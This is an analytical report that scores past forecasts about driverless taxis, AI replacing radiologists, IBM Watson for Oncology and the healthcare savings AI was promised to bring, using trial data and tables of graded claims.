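To reach 95% by the end of 2030, Waymo and its rivals would have to double their mileage every three and a half months for four years. Waymo more than tripled its annual rides in 2025. If it tripled them every year until 2030, it would have about 0.4% of American miles. Growth in California has been slower, with 50% more rides in September 2026 than a year earlier.

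RethinkX counted its ten years from regulatory approval, so the period arguably started late. California's utilities regulator allowed paid driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco in August 2023, but a rapid switch had not followed three years later. Waymo's passengers were then travelling about 17 million miles a quarter, equal to 0.02% of the roughly 80 billion miles Californians drove.

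The likelier explanation is that rides never became cheap. At the February 2026 hearing, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio said Waymo charged about as much as Uber despite having no driver to pay. One reason is that Waymo's cars had no rider for 47.9% of their miles in California in the third quarter, according to Hubbard's figures. The cars also needed remote help about four times in every 100 rides. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter on revenue of $372 million.

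Those accounts are also relevant to Intel's forecast of an $800 billion passenger economy by 2035. Revenue at that rate is about $1.5 billion a year, and it would have to double every year for nine years to reach Intel's figure. Operators in China and elsewhere would supply some of the difference, and a boom is possible, but the forecast is off track.

### Wrong date, wrong product, wrong company

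A forecast of this kind can be wrong about the date, the type of product that succeeds, or who makes it. The four companies' records differ a good deal when these errors are considered separately.

| Company | Date | Product | Company that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | About right for a first driverless taxi service, too early for high volumes | Right: taxis in limited areas | Wrong: Waymo |
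| Lyft | Much too early | Right: shared fleets | Mostly wrong: Waymo, largely through its own app |
| Tesla | Much too early | Wrong so far: private cars | Wrong so far: Waymo leads |
| Waymo | Slightly too early for the first service, much too early for a large fleet | Right: taxis | Right |

These errors matter to different people. A Ford shareholder lost money because a different company succeeded, but a city official who read Ford's announcement would have been right to prepare for driverless taxis in limited areas from 2021. IHS, BCG in 2015 and McKinsey mostly forecast shares of new-car sales, which led readers to expect driverless cars in showrooms. An official who relied on those forecasts would have watched the wrong market, even if the dates had been correct.

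The optimists were also right that the technology would work, which many engineers doubted in 2016. People now pay to ride in driverless cars, most of which are electric, as Lyft and RethinkX expected. The promise of safety has also held up so far. Mauricio Peña of Waymo told senators that over its first 170 million miles, the company's cars were one-tenth as likely as human drivers to have a serious crash. The comparison is Waymo's own, but it is based on far more autonomous driving than anyone had done in 2016.

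The worst errors were about how soon driverless taxis would replace private cars. Getting the first driverless taxi onto the road was largely a software problem, and Waymo solved it close to the date Ford had given. Replacing private cars also requires factories, depots, permission from each state and fares low enough to make people sell their cars. Zimmer and RethinkX allowed five to ten years for all of this.

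### Grades

Eleven of the claims below predicted that something would happen by a date now past. They earned 1 point, or 9%, compared with 41% for similar claims by witnesses at the vehicle hearings. The gap partly reflects which announcements became famous. Some of the misses also overlap, since Reed's statement repeats Tesla's mistake and IHS made much the same forecast twice. But Lyft appears in both groups. Its witness told Congress about a pilot ten months away, which took place, and its president publicly predicted the end of car ownership.

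| Claim | Source | Year | Wording | Due date | Grade | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230,000 self-driving cars will be sold worldwide in 2025 | IHS | 2014 | Outside prediction | 2025 | Miss (0) | Too high |
| About 13% of new cars will be partly or fully autonomous | BCG | 2015 | Outside prediction | 2025 | Partial (0.5) | Too low for partial autonomy; too high for full |
| 12 million fully autonomous cars could be sold a year | BCG | 2015 | Potential claim | 2035 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |
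| Fully autonomous cars are unlikely to be on the market before 2020 | McKinsey | 2016 | Lower bound | 2020 | Hit (1) | None |
| Up to 15% of new cars could be fully autonomous | McKinsey | 2016 | Potential claim | 2030 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |
| Nearly 600,000 self-driving cars will be sold worldwide in 2025 | IHS | 2016 | Outside prediction | 2025 | Miss (0) | Too high |
| 21 million self-driving cars will be sold worldwide in 2035 | IHS | 2016 | Outside prediction | 2035 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |
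| Ford will have a high-volume driverless taxi without a steering wheel | Ford | 2016 | Plan | 2021 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor at least 1.9 |
| Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides | Zimmer (Lyft) | 2016 | Plan | 2021 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor at least 2 |
| Private car ownership will all but end in major US cities | Zimmer (Lyft) | 2016 | Outside prediction | 2025 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor at least 1.1 |
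| A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | Musk (Tesla) | 2016 | Plan | 2017 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor about 8 |
| Tesla may start to make a fully autonomous vehicle | Tesla, as reported by Sen. Reed | 2016 | Plan | 2017 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor about 8 |
| Fully self-driving cars are still years away from the public | Sen. Collins | 2016 | Lower bound | 2018 | Hit (1) | None |
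| A quarter of US miles could be in shared self-driving electric cars | BCG | 2017 | Potential claim | 2030 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |
| Self-driving fleets will provide 95% of US passenger miles | RethinkX | 2017 | Outside prediction | 2030 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |
| Self-driving vehicles will create a passenger economy of $800 billion, then $7 trillion | Strategy Analytics for Intel, cited by Brockman | 2017 | Outside prediction | 2035 and 2050 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |
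| Lyft will provide one billion electric autonomous rides a year | Lyft | 2017 | Plan | 2025 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor at least 1.1 |
| Waymo will open a self-driving service to the public | Waymo | 2018 | Plan | 2018 | Partial (0.5) | Narrower in form; delay factor about 3 for driverless rides |
| Up to 20,000 Jaguars will join Waymo's fleet and could serve a million trips a day | Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover | 2018 | Potential claim | End of 2021 | Miss (0) | Too high; delay factor at least 2.3 |
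| Up to 62,000 more minivans will join Waymo's fleet | Waymo and FCA US | 2018 | Potential claim | None | Cannot be scored | Too high so far |

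## Medicine: whether machines would replace diagnosticians

In 2016 several prominent researchers predicted that computers would soon diagnose illness better than doctors, and one made the prediction directly to Congress. As with self-driving cars, the forecasters mixed a technical claim with a claim about a market. Software might learn to read an X-ray as well as a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, without reducing the number of radiologists hospitals need.

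### What the forecasters said

Andrew McAfee told the Joint Economic Committee on 25 May 2016 that if a piece of technology was not already the world's best medical diagnostician, "I think it will be fairly quickly". The Washington Examiner's *Lawmakers* quotes a shorter version from his testimony, "it soon will be", but wrongly says the hearing was on a Thursday rather than a Wednesday.

Later in the hearing, McAfee gave a more specific timeframe than "soon", telling Senator Mike Lee of Utah that medical diagnosticians, lawyers and financial advisers would see "a lot of automation" in the next five to ten years. In the same answer, he called programming relatively safe. Harry Holzer was more doubtful about medicine and said that technology could handle some diagnostics but not many others.

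The most detailed forecast, Obermeyer and Emanuel's *Predicting the Future* (2016), appeared that September in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It explained that older medical software applied rules written by experts, whereas machine learning finds its own rules and can treat every pixel of a scan as a variable. Because radiologists and pathologists (who examine tissue samples) mostly interpret images, the two physicians expected software to "displace much of the work" of both in "years, not decades". They expected algorithms that predict what will happen to a patient to come into use within five years, and better diagnosis in general to take about ten, partly because there is often no agreed correct diagnosis for a machine to learn from.

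Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, was blunter at a conference in Toronto late that year. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic also quotes him as saying "it might be 10". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

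Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told The Economist that AI would replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants, according to *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology*, a study of French medical students.

In June 2018, Fei-Fei Li told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that machines were "unlikely to replace nurses and doctors" but would help them greatly with diagnosis. She gave no date for this prediction. Her written testimony lists the skills she thought safe: solving complex problems in uncertain situations, bedside manner and an emotional connection with patients.

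These forecasters were partly answering different questions, so the software's accuracy, its use in hospitals and the demand for radiologists need to be checked separately. Software can outperform radiologists on a defined task before hospitals use it much, and hospitals can use it every day while hiring more radiologists.

### Mammograms

Breast screening has some of the strongest evidence because researchers have run large randomised trials. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had the usual two readers. For the other half, software rated each mammogram's risk, sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to see.

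*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results. The detection rates below are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
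| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The researchers wanted to rule out that AI raised the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial narrowly passed, though the 12% fall could be due to chance.

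The gain in sensitivity needs some care too. It follows from the first two rows:

sensitivity = 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 would have been found later or never. The expert panel thinks most of the extra detections were useful, because they were mainly small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which showed a smaller gain in detection, with 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it.

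MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, but Hinton had predicted that AI alone would outperform radiologists. A trial in Stockholm came closer to testing his prediction. Karin Dembrower and colleagues reported in 2023 that, among 55,581 women, software alone found 246 cancers, two radiologists found 250, and one radiologist with the software found 261. On this one task, software alone did about as well as two radiologists. These trials support Obermeyer and Emanuel's 2016 claim that algorithms could replace the second reader of a mammogram.

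### Other diagnoses

General-purpose models have done well on written cases. In April 2026, Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues published a study in *Science* that included randomly selected emergency room patients at a large hospital. They gave a preview version of OpenAI's o1 the written records and asked for a diagnosis. The model had only the limited information available to the doctors at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

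This study is the best evidence for McAfee's prediction. It also weakens part of Li's case, since emergency room doctors solve complex problems under uncertainty. The study tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, so it probably understates what models could do by the time it was published. But this part of the study compared the model with only two experienced physicians, and neither the model nor the physicians had to examine patients. Medical Brief quotes a warning that the result does not show that AI is safe for routine clinical use.

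Models did worse when they had to choose which test results to see. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) describes a test on real chest-pain cases in which a model sees only the results it requests. When models missed a heart attack, they had typically checked about one of the three available results for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Emergency doctors compare results over time to see how the level changes.

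Images were harder still for general-purpose models:

| Reader | Score on 50 difficult radiology cases |
|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |

The test is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). CRASH Lab, which developed it, reported the Gemini score in a later post, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. With 50 cases, a score of 51% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the model's lead over trainees may be due to chance, but the radiologists' lead over the model is too large for that. The cases were "spot diagnoses" chosen to be difficult, and several generations of models have been released since, so the gap on ordinary scans in late 2026 may be much smaller.

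Some weaknesses have persisted. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases, each with a feature known to mislead anyone who relies on pattern-matching, and found that the models stopped at the first finding in an image. Selecting such cases makes failure likely, so the result is weak evidence of average performance, but radiologists also have to catch the unusual second finding. A larger version of the radiology exam, with 200 cases and 16 models, allowed the answer "I don't know", but The Decoder reports that many models still gave wrong answers with full confidence.

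### Approved devices and actual use

The US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,200 medical devices with AI by mid-2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology, but that count doesn't measure how much doctors use them. A 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology found that 48% of respondents used AI in their practice, though members interested in AI were probably more likely to reply.

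American insurance claims suggest much lower use. Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues searched claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found only two AI procedures with more than 10,000 claims, one for heart disease and one for diabetic eye damage. Hospitals can't bill separately for most AI tools, so claims miss much of their use, but there would have been more claims if AI had taken over diagnosis.

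*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers more than 460,000 women at 12 sites in Germany. Radiologists who used AI found about 18% more cancers per 1,000 women than those who did not, but they chose when to use it, so the comparison is weaker than the one in the Swedish trial.

Obermeyer and Emanuel's five-year forecast for prognostic algorithms came true. By 2019 cancer doctors at the University of Pennsylvania were receiving lists of patients whom software had flagged as likely to die within six months, so they could discuss the patients' wishes in time. Hundreds of American hospitals also adopted a sepsis warning from Epic, a medical records company, but researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital. Prognostic software came into wide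 use before it was reliably accurate, the reverse of what happened in radiology.

The forecast for pathologists had a weaker basis. Obermeyer and Emanuel described them as interpreting digitised images, but most still looked at glass slides through a microscope. The FDA did not allow a digital system for making primary diagnoses from slides until April 2017.

### A shortage of radiologists

The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in the ten years after Hinton's remark, according to an economist cited in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A recruitment platform counted 7,469 open jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000.

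Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Mousa puts average pay lower, at $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the decade, so pay rose by between 10% and 20% in real terms, depending on which pay figure is right.

Some employers expanded much faster. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55% after 2016, to 400, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* in Radiology Business.

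Following Hinton's advice would have done real harm. Radiologists in the United States train for at least five years after medical school, so anyone who started in mid-2017 qualified in 2022 at the earliest. If programmes had closed in 2017, the country would have lost five classes of roughly 1,000 radiologists each by mid-2026, and the number of unfilled jobs might have been two-thirds higher.

No country closed its radiology training programmes, but the predictions may have put some students off. The junior doctor who wrote the New Republic article knew a few people who chose other careers because of them. In France, radiology fell from first place among specialties in 2012 to seventh in 2017, and the French study links the fall to talk of AI. But most of that period came before Hinton spoke, so his remark can explain only a small part of the fall.

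### Why accuracy did not cut demand

The usual explanation is that radiologists do much more than read images. Mousa puts diagnosis at about a third of their time. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors, teach, and in some cases operate on patients. A second explanation is rising demand for scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 25% increase in radiologists' caseloads between 2018 and early 2025.

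A rough calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose AI halves the time spent on reading, and all of a radiologist's other work grows in line with the number of scans. The need for radiologists then changes by a factor of

1.25 × (⅓ × ½ + ⅔) ≈ 1.04

so hospitals need 4% more radiologists despite a large saving. If AI did all of the reading, the factor would be 1.25 × ⅔, or about 0.83, and they would need 17% fewer. The mix of tasks protects radiologists from partial automation, but not from complete automation of reading.

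Radiologists who do little besides read scans should have been the first to be replaced. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, had such a job for a decade, reading 150 to 200 studies in each night shift. He instead cofounded a company whose software helps radiologists by drafting the conclusions of their reports. By his account, it saves them close to an hour per shift.

A better explanation is that the tools are narrow. Mousa points out that most radiology models look for one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models the job task by task, concludes that the detection and triage tools already on the market will barely reduce workload. It forecasts larger savings from software that drafts reports, offset by growth in scanning, and concludes that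 job losses are unlikely in the next five years.

It is less clear how much AI increased the number of scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez credits AI with making imaging cheaper and faster, but also mentions an ageing population and wider insurance cover, which are enough to explain growth of about 3% a year.

Payment and liability rules, the third common explanation, keep a human in the process but can't explain the shortage. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Private insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty program could harm many patients. But Britain's health service isn't subject to Medicare's billing rule, and the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that it had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024. German screening programmes are also short of radiologists.

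In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye damage without a doctor reading the image. Medicare pays for such tests, and the maker accepts liability for the system's errors. Even so, Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for AI eye tests by mid-2023, so removing the legal barriers was not enough to make the technology spread quickly. Legal barriers may become the main obstacle once a single system can read most kinds of scan.

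### Was Hinton early or wrong?

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* also reports that he thought he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists to work with AI.

This view has some support. Software matches specialists at reading mammograms, and the best score by a general-purpose model on the difficult radiology cases rose from 30% to 51% within a few months of the exam's release. If such a model outperforms radiologists on everyday scans by 2028, Hinton's five-year forecast will have a delay factor of about 2.4, no worse than many of the vehicle forecasts.

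But the correction makes Hinton's claim more modest than the one his audience heard. A comment in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took him to mean that radiologists would be completely replaceable by November 2026, apart from legal requirements. Li also expected machines to help with diagnosis, so the direction of change was never much in dispute.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction, which was within his expertise, from his advice about training, which depended on hospitals, insurers and patients. The advice would have been bad even if the prediction had been only a few years early, because people who began training in 2017 have worked for several years in an understaffed profession.

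Gans also argues that because radiologists were among the workers most exposed to AI, their continued employment should reassure everyone else. That argument holds for narrow tools, but radiologists' employment is weaker evidence about a system that can read any scan, because no hospital had yet relied on one.

### Grades

We grade Hinton's forecast at ten years, its outer limit. It would be a miss at five years. We interpret McAfee's "soon" based on the five to ten years he mentioned later in the hearing, and we take "years, not decades" to mean less than ten years. We list Hinton's advice in a separate row because it implied that the existing supply of radiologists would be enough.

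The four scorable claims about what software would do earned 2.5 points out of 4. The two about needing specialists less earned none.

| Claim | Source | Year | Wording | Due date | Grade | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world's best medical diagnostician will be a piece of technology | McAfee | 2016 | Outside prediction | 2026 | Partial (0.5) | Narrower in form: written cases |
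| Diagnosticians, lawyers and financial advisers will see a lot of automation | McAfee | 2016 | Outside prediction | 2026 | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| Algorithms that predict patients' outcomes will come into use | Obermeyer and Emanuel | 2016 | Outside prediction | 2021 | Hit (1) | None |
| Machine learning will displace much of the work of radiologists and pathologists | Obermeyer and Emanuel | 2016 | Outside prediction | 2026 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor at least 1 |
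| Machine learning will improve diagnostic accuracy | Obermeyer and Emanuel | 2016 | Outside prediction | 2026 | Partial (0.5) | Narrower in form: mainly screening |
| Deep learning will do better than radiologists | Hinton | 2016 | Outside prediction | 2026 | Partial (0.5) | Narrower in form: some reading tasks |
| There are enough radiologists already, so training can stop | Hinton | 2016 | Outside prediction | 2026 | Miss (0) | Too low for demand |
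| AI will replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants | Ng | 2016 | Outside prediction | None | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| Machines are unlikely to replace nurses and doctors | Li | 2018 | Lower bound | None | Cannot be scored | None so far |

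## Medicine: IBM Watson and the promised savings

McAfee, Hinton and Li forecast what medical software would be able to do. Companies and governments also forecast how much money it would earn or save and how many deaths it would prevent. IBM made the best-known of these forecasts, for Watson, the computer system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

### IBM's targets

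In October 2013 Virginia Rometty, IBM's chief executive, told other executives that her goal for Watson was $10 billion in annual revenue within ten years. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in January 2014, according to IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?* (2014). The leaked transcript also included a plan to reach $1 billion by 2018. SiliconANGLE's *IBM struggling to monetize Watson* (2014) instead gave 2018 as the deadline for both figures. Watson had so far earned less than $100 million.

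IBM missed the $10 billion target by a wide margin. In 2023 its orders for watsonx, a newer line of AI products, were still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The $1 billion target is harder to judge, because IBM reported Watson's sales only as part of larger divisions. According to MM+M, a trade magazine, the Watson Health division had nearly $1 billion in revenue by 2021 but made no profit. Much of that revenue came from health data companies that IBM had bought.

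In a television interview in June 2017, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*, Rometty predicted that by the end of the year about a billion people would interact with Watson and that it would "impact" 20,000 cancer patients. Scribani's account of the Davos meeting that January had already included the same figure of a billion. IBM counted more than 100,000 "patients and consumers touched by Watson Health" in its 2017 annual report, but most of the billion would have used Watson elsewhere, for example in customer-service chatbots. Nobody can check the billion-person forecast without knowing what counts as interacting with Watson.

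The forecast of 20,000 patients was correct. In Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018), IBM's John Kelly said the company's three cancer tools had reached 84,000 patients, nearly double the number six months earlier, so the total at the end of 2017 was at least 42,000.

Rometty's third forecast was that IBM would be able to "address, diagnose and treat" most of the world's cancer. IBM made a more modest promise in the headline of its press release *ASCO 2017* (2017), that Watson for Oncology, its main cancer product, would cover 80% of cancer types by the end of the year. In the French version, IBM promised 80% of cancer cases, which is easier because a few types are very common. IBM added prostate cancer on the day of the release, bringing the product's total to seven cancers. An IBM executive quoted by Fudzilla later put the total at 13 cancers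 and about 70%, so the forecast earns a partial grade.

### How Watson for Oncology worked

Watson for Oncology suggested treatments for patients who already had a diagnosis. A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details, and the system sorted possible treatments into recommended (green), for consideration (orange) and not recommended (red). It also searched medical journals for studies to display beside its suggestions.

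Some hospitals believed that Watson's suggestions came from those studies or from the experience of doctors around the world. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of an investigation by the health news site STAT, found that the suggestions came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. These doctors told IBM's engineers how they would treat patients with particular characteristics, then reinforced the training with cases from their hospital, but Watson did not learn from whether the patients survived.

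STAT's reporters watched three of the doctors train the system on bladder cancer. The doctors had to choose a colour for each treatment option for patients after six rounds of chemotherapy had failed, although there was little evidence for any of them. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," one doctor said.

This design had several practical consequences:

- Doctors had to update the system by hand. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that a single conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week, and Watson could not change that fast.
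- Its advice reflected American practice. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the breast cancer treatment that Watson recommended most often.
- It could not explain its choices. A Korean surgeon found that it recommended a drug for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had.

IBM originally wanted Watson to read patients' records directly. But in 2013 researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering reported that it found all the key data in a record less than half the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facing Doubters, IBM Expands Plans for Watson* (2014). Doctors' notes, unlike quiz questions, are full of abbreviations and inconsistent terms. Watson could reproduce the written guidelines when given tidy data, but Kris pointed out that simpler software could do that too.

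In July 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* (2018) quotes them as citing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to the documents, this happened because Watson was trained on small numbers of invented patients.

The strongest case for Watson came from a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to a manager whose company owned most of the hospital. Watson's advice, which came from a leading New York hospital, was probably better than a generalist's, but nobody measured whether the patients lived longer.

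### MD Anderson's $62 million

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, was one of Watson's first medical customers. It set out to build its own advisory system to read the records of patients with leukaemia or lung cancer, suggest care and match them with clinical trials. ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) reported in February that the university had put the project on hold after costs spiralled.

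University auditors found that the centre had spent $62.1 million and skirted procurement rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). IBM received about $39 million of this, and PwC received more than $20 million for business planning. The centre had also moved to a new electronic records system, and nobody had connected the Watson adviser to it.

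An IBM executive correctly told BioWorld that the audit "was not an assessment of the technology". BioWorld put the adviser's accuracy at almost 90%. In a 2018 paper, however, the MD Anderson team reported that it was over 90% accurate at extracting clear facts such as a diagnosis, but only about 65% accurate on the timing of treatments. The magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Dark Daily, concluded that Watson could not draw insights from new medical literature on its own.

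Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that the largest obstacle was a shortage of data. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients are too few to show which small groups respond to which drugs, and no network of hospitals was supplying data on more, a problem that better software would not have solved.

### Agreement with doctors

Most published studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with a hospital's own specialists. IBM's 2017 press release reports agreement of 96% for lung cancer in Bangalore and 73% for high-risk colon cancer in South Korea. A Danish hospital found only about 33% agreement and decided not to buy the system. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies, in which agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients,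 for advanced disease and in places where the recommended drugs were hard to get.

The result also depends on what counts as agreement. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined seven studies that gave full details for 1,738 patients:

| Watson's rating of the treatment the specialists chose | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 959 | 55% |
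| For consideration | 503 | 29% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 10% |
| Not among Watson's options | 110 | 6% |

Agreement is 84% if treatments marked "for consideration" count and 55% if they don't. The looser definition makes it easier to agree by chance. If Watson marked three of a patient's six possible treatments as "recommended" or "for consideration", a doctor choosing at random would agree with it half the time.

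Even perfect agreement with doctors would show only that Watson could copy current practice, which is of little use to a hospital with good specialists. To find out whether Watson improved care, IBM would have needed a trial comparing patients' outcomes with and without it, and the company had not completed one by September 2017.

By 2018 more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had halted or shrunk their cancer projects, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*. IBM later withdrew Watson for Oncology. In 2022 it sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, reportedly for just over $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion on the companies that made up the division.

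### Accenture's $150 billion

Consultancies were meanwhile forecasting how much AI would save health systems. Accenture, which had also forecast that growth rates would double, wrote in 2017 that AI "can potentially create $150 billion in annual savings" for American healthcare by 2026. Trade press coverage was soon less cautious. Miliard, in *Accenture*, described the applications as "well on their way to saving the industry $150 billion".

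Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence* adds up the estimated savings from ten uses of AI. The largest are from robot-assisted surgery ($40 billion), virtual nursing assistants ($20 billion) and help with administrative work ($18 billion). Diagnosis and image reading, the subject of most public predictions about medical AI, account for only $8 billion. The report describes its method in two sentences, which mention experts, market trends and clinical studies but give no formula or range.

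The surgery figure is hard to believe, because it covers orthopaedic operations alone. Americans have well over a million hip and knee replacements a year. If there are 1.3 million and each costs $25,000, the total is

1.3 million × $25,000 = $32.5 billion

so robots would have to save more than the entire cost of these operations. Spinal surgery and broken bones add to the bill, but robots would still have to make a very large part of orthopaedic surgery free.

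No official statistic measures what AI saves in healthcare. Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* that wider use could save 5% to 10% of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year. This is another estimate of potential savings. They also noted that healthcare was slower than other industries to adopt AI. The most popular recent use is software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates such products, concluded in 2025 that the software seemed to reduce burnout but that its financial effect was unclear.

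Total health spending doesn't show whether the promised savings happened either. In early 2018 government actuaries projected spending of $5.7 trillion in 2026. Spending had already reached $5.3 trillion in 2024, after growing by more than 7% in each of two years, and the total for 2026 is probably about $6 trillion. A saving of $150 billion would be 2.5% of that, which is smaller than the error in the projection. Higher inflation than the actuaries expected could explain the whole error. The figures show no sign of large savings, but moderate savings might not be visible in them.

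In 2018, two other firms forecast savings with less hedging. ABI Research put an unqualified prediction in the headline of *AI to Save Healthcare Sector US$52 Billion in 2021* (2018), but acknowledged in the text that only a few applications had become products in wide use. The market research firm Frost & Sullivan expected savings of more than $150 billion by 2025 in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare to reach $6.16 by 2022* (2018). Both forecasts have the same problem as Accenture's.

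### A $6.6 billion market

Sales are easier to check than savings. In January 2016, Frost & Sullivan (2016) estimated that the market for AI in healthcare would grow from $633.8 million in 2014 to $6.66 billion in 2021, or 40% a year. Accenture repeated the forecast under a chart labelled "Accenture analysis", with the original source in a footnote, and Leaf (2017), in *Where Artificial Intelligence Will Pay Off Most in Health Care*, credited it to Accenture. Accenture also wrote that the market would grow more than tenfold in five years. The original forecast allowed seven. At 40% a year, five years of growth gives

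1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4

or about half as much.

Frost & Sullivan's forecast for 2021 was about right. Two market research firms later put that year's market at $6.9 billion (MarketsandMarkets) and $10.4 billion (Grand View Research). Frost & Sullivan published a lower forecast in 2018, but it covered only healthcare IT, so the two are not directly comparable. Healthcare Innovation's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare to reach $6.16 by 2022* reports that the 2018 forecast was for growth of 68.55% a year, which implies sales of about $0.76 billion in 2018. The earlier forecast implied $2.4 billion for that year.

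Frost & Sullivan also suggested in 2016 that by 2025 AI could be involved in everything from managing the health of whole populations to "digital avatars capable of answering specific patient queries". This prediction was correct. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. The firm gave no date for its claim that AI could cut treatment costs by as much as half.

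### Horvitz's "sleeping giant"

Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, testified at the Senate's November 2016 hearing. In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), he called AI "a sleeping giant for healthcare". He cited studies that put deaths from preventable hospital errors at more than 250,000 or 400,000 a year, and told senators that systems for catching errors "could save tens of thousands of patients per year".

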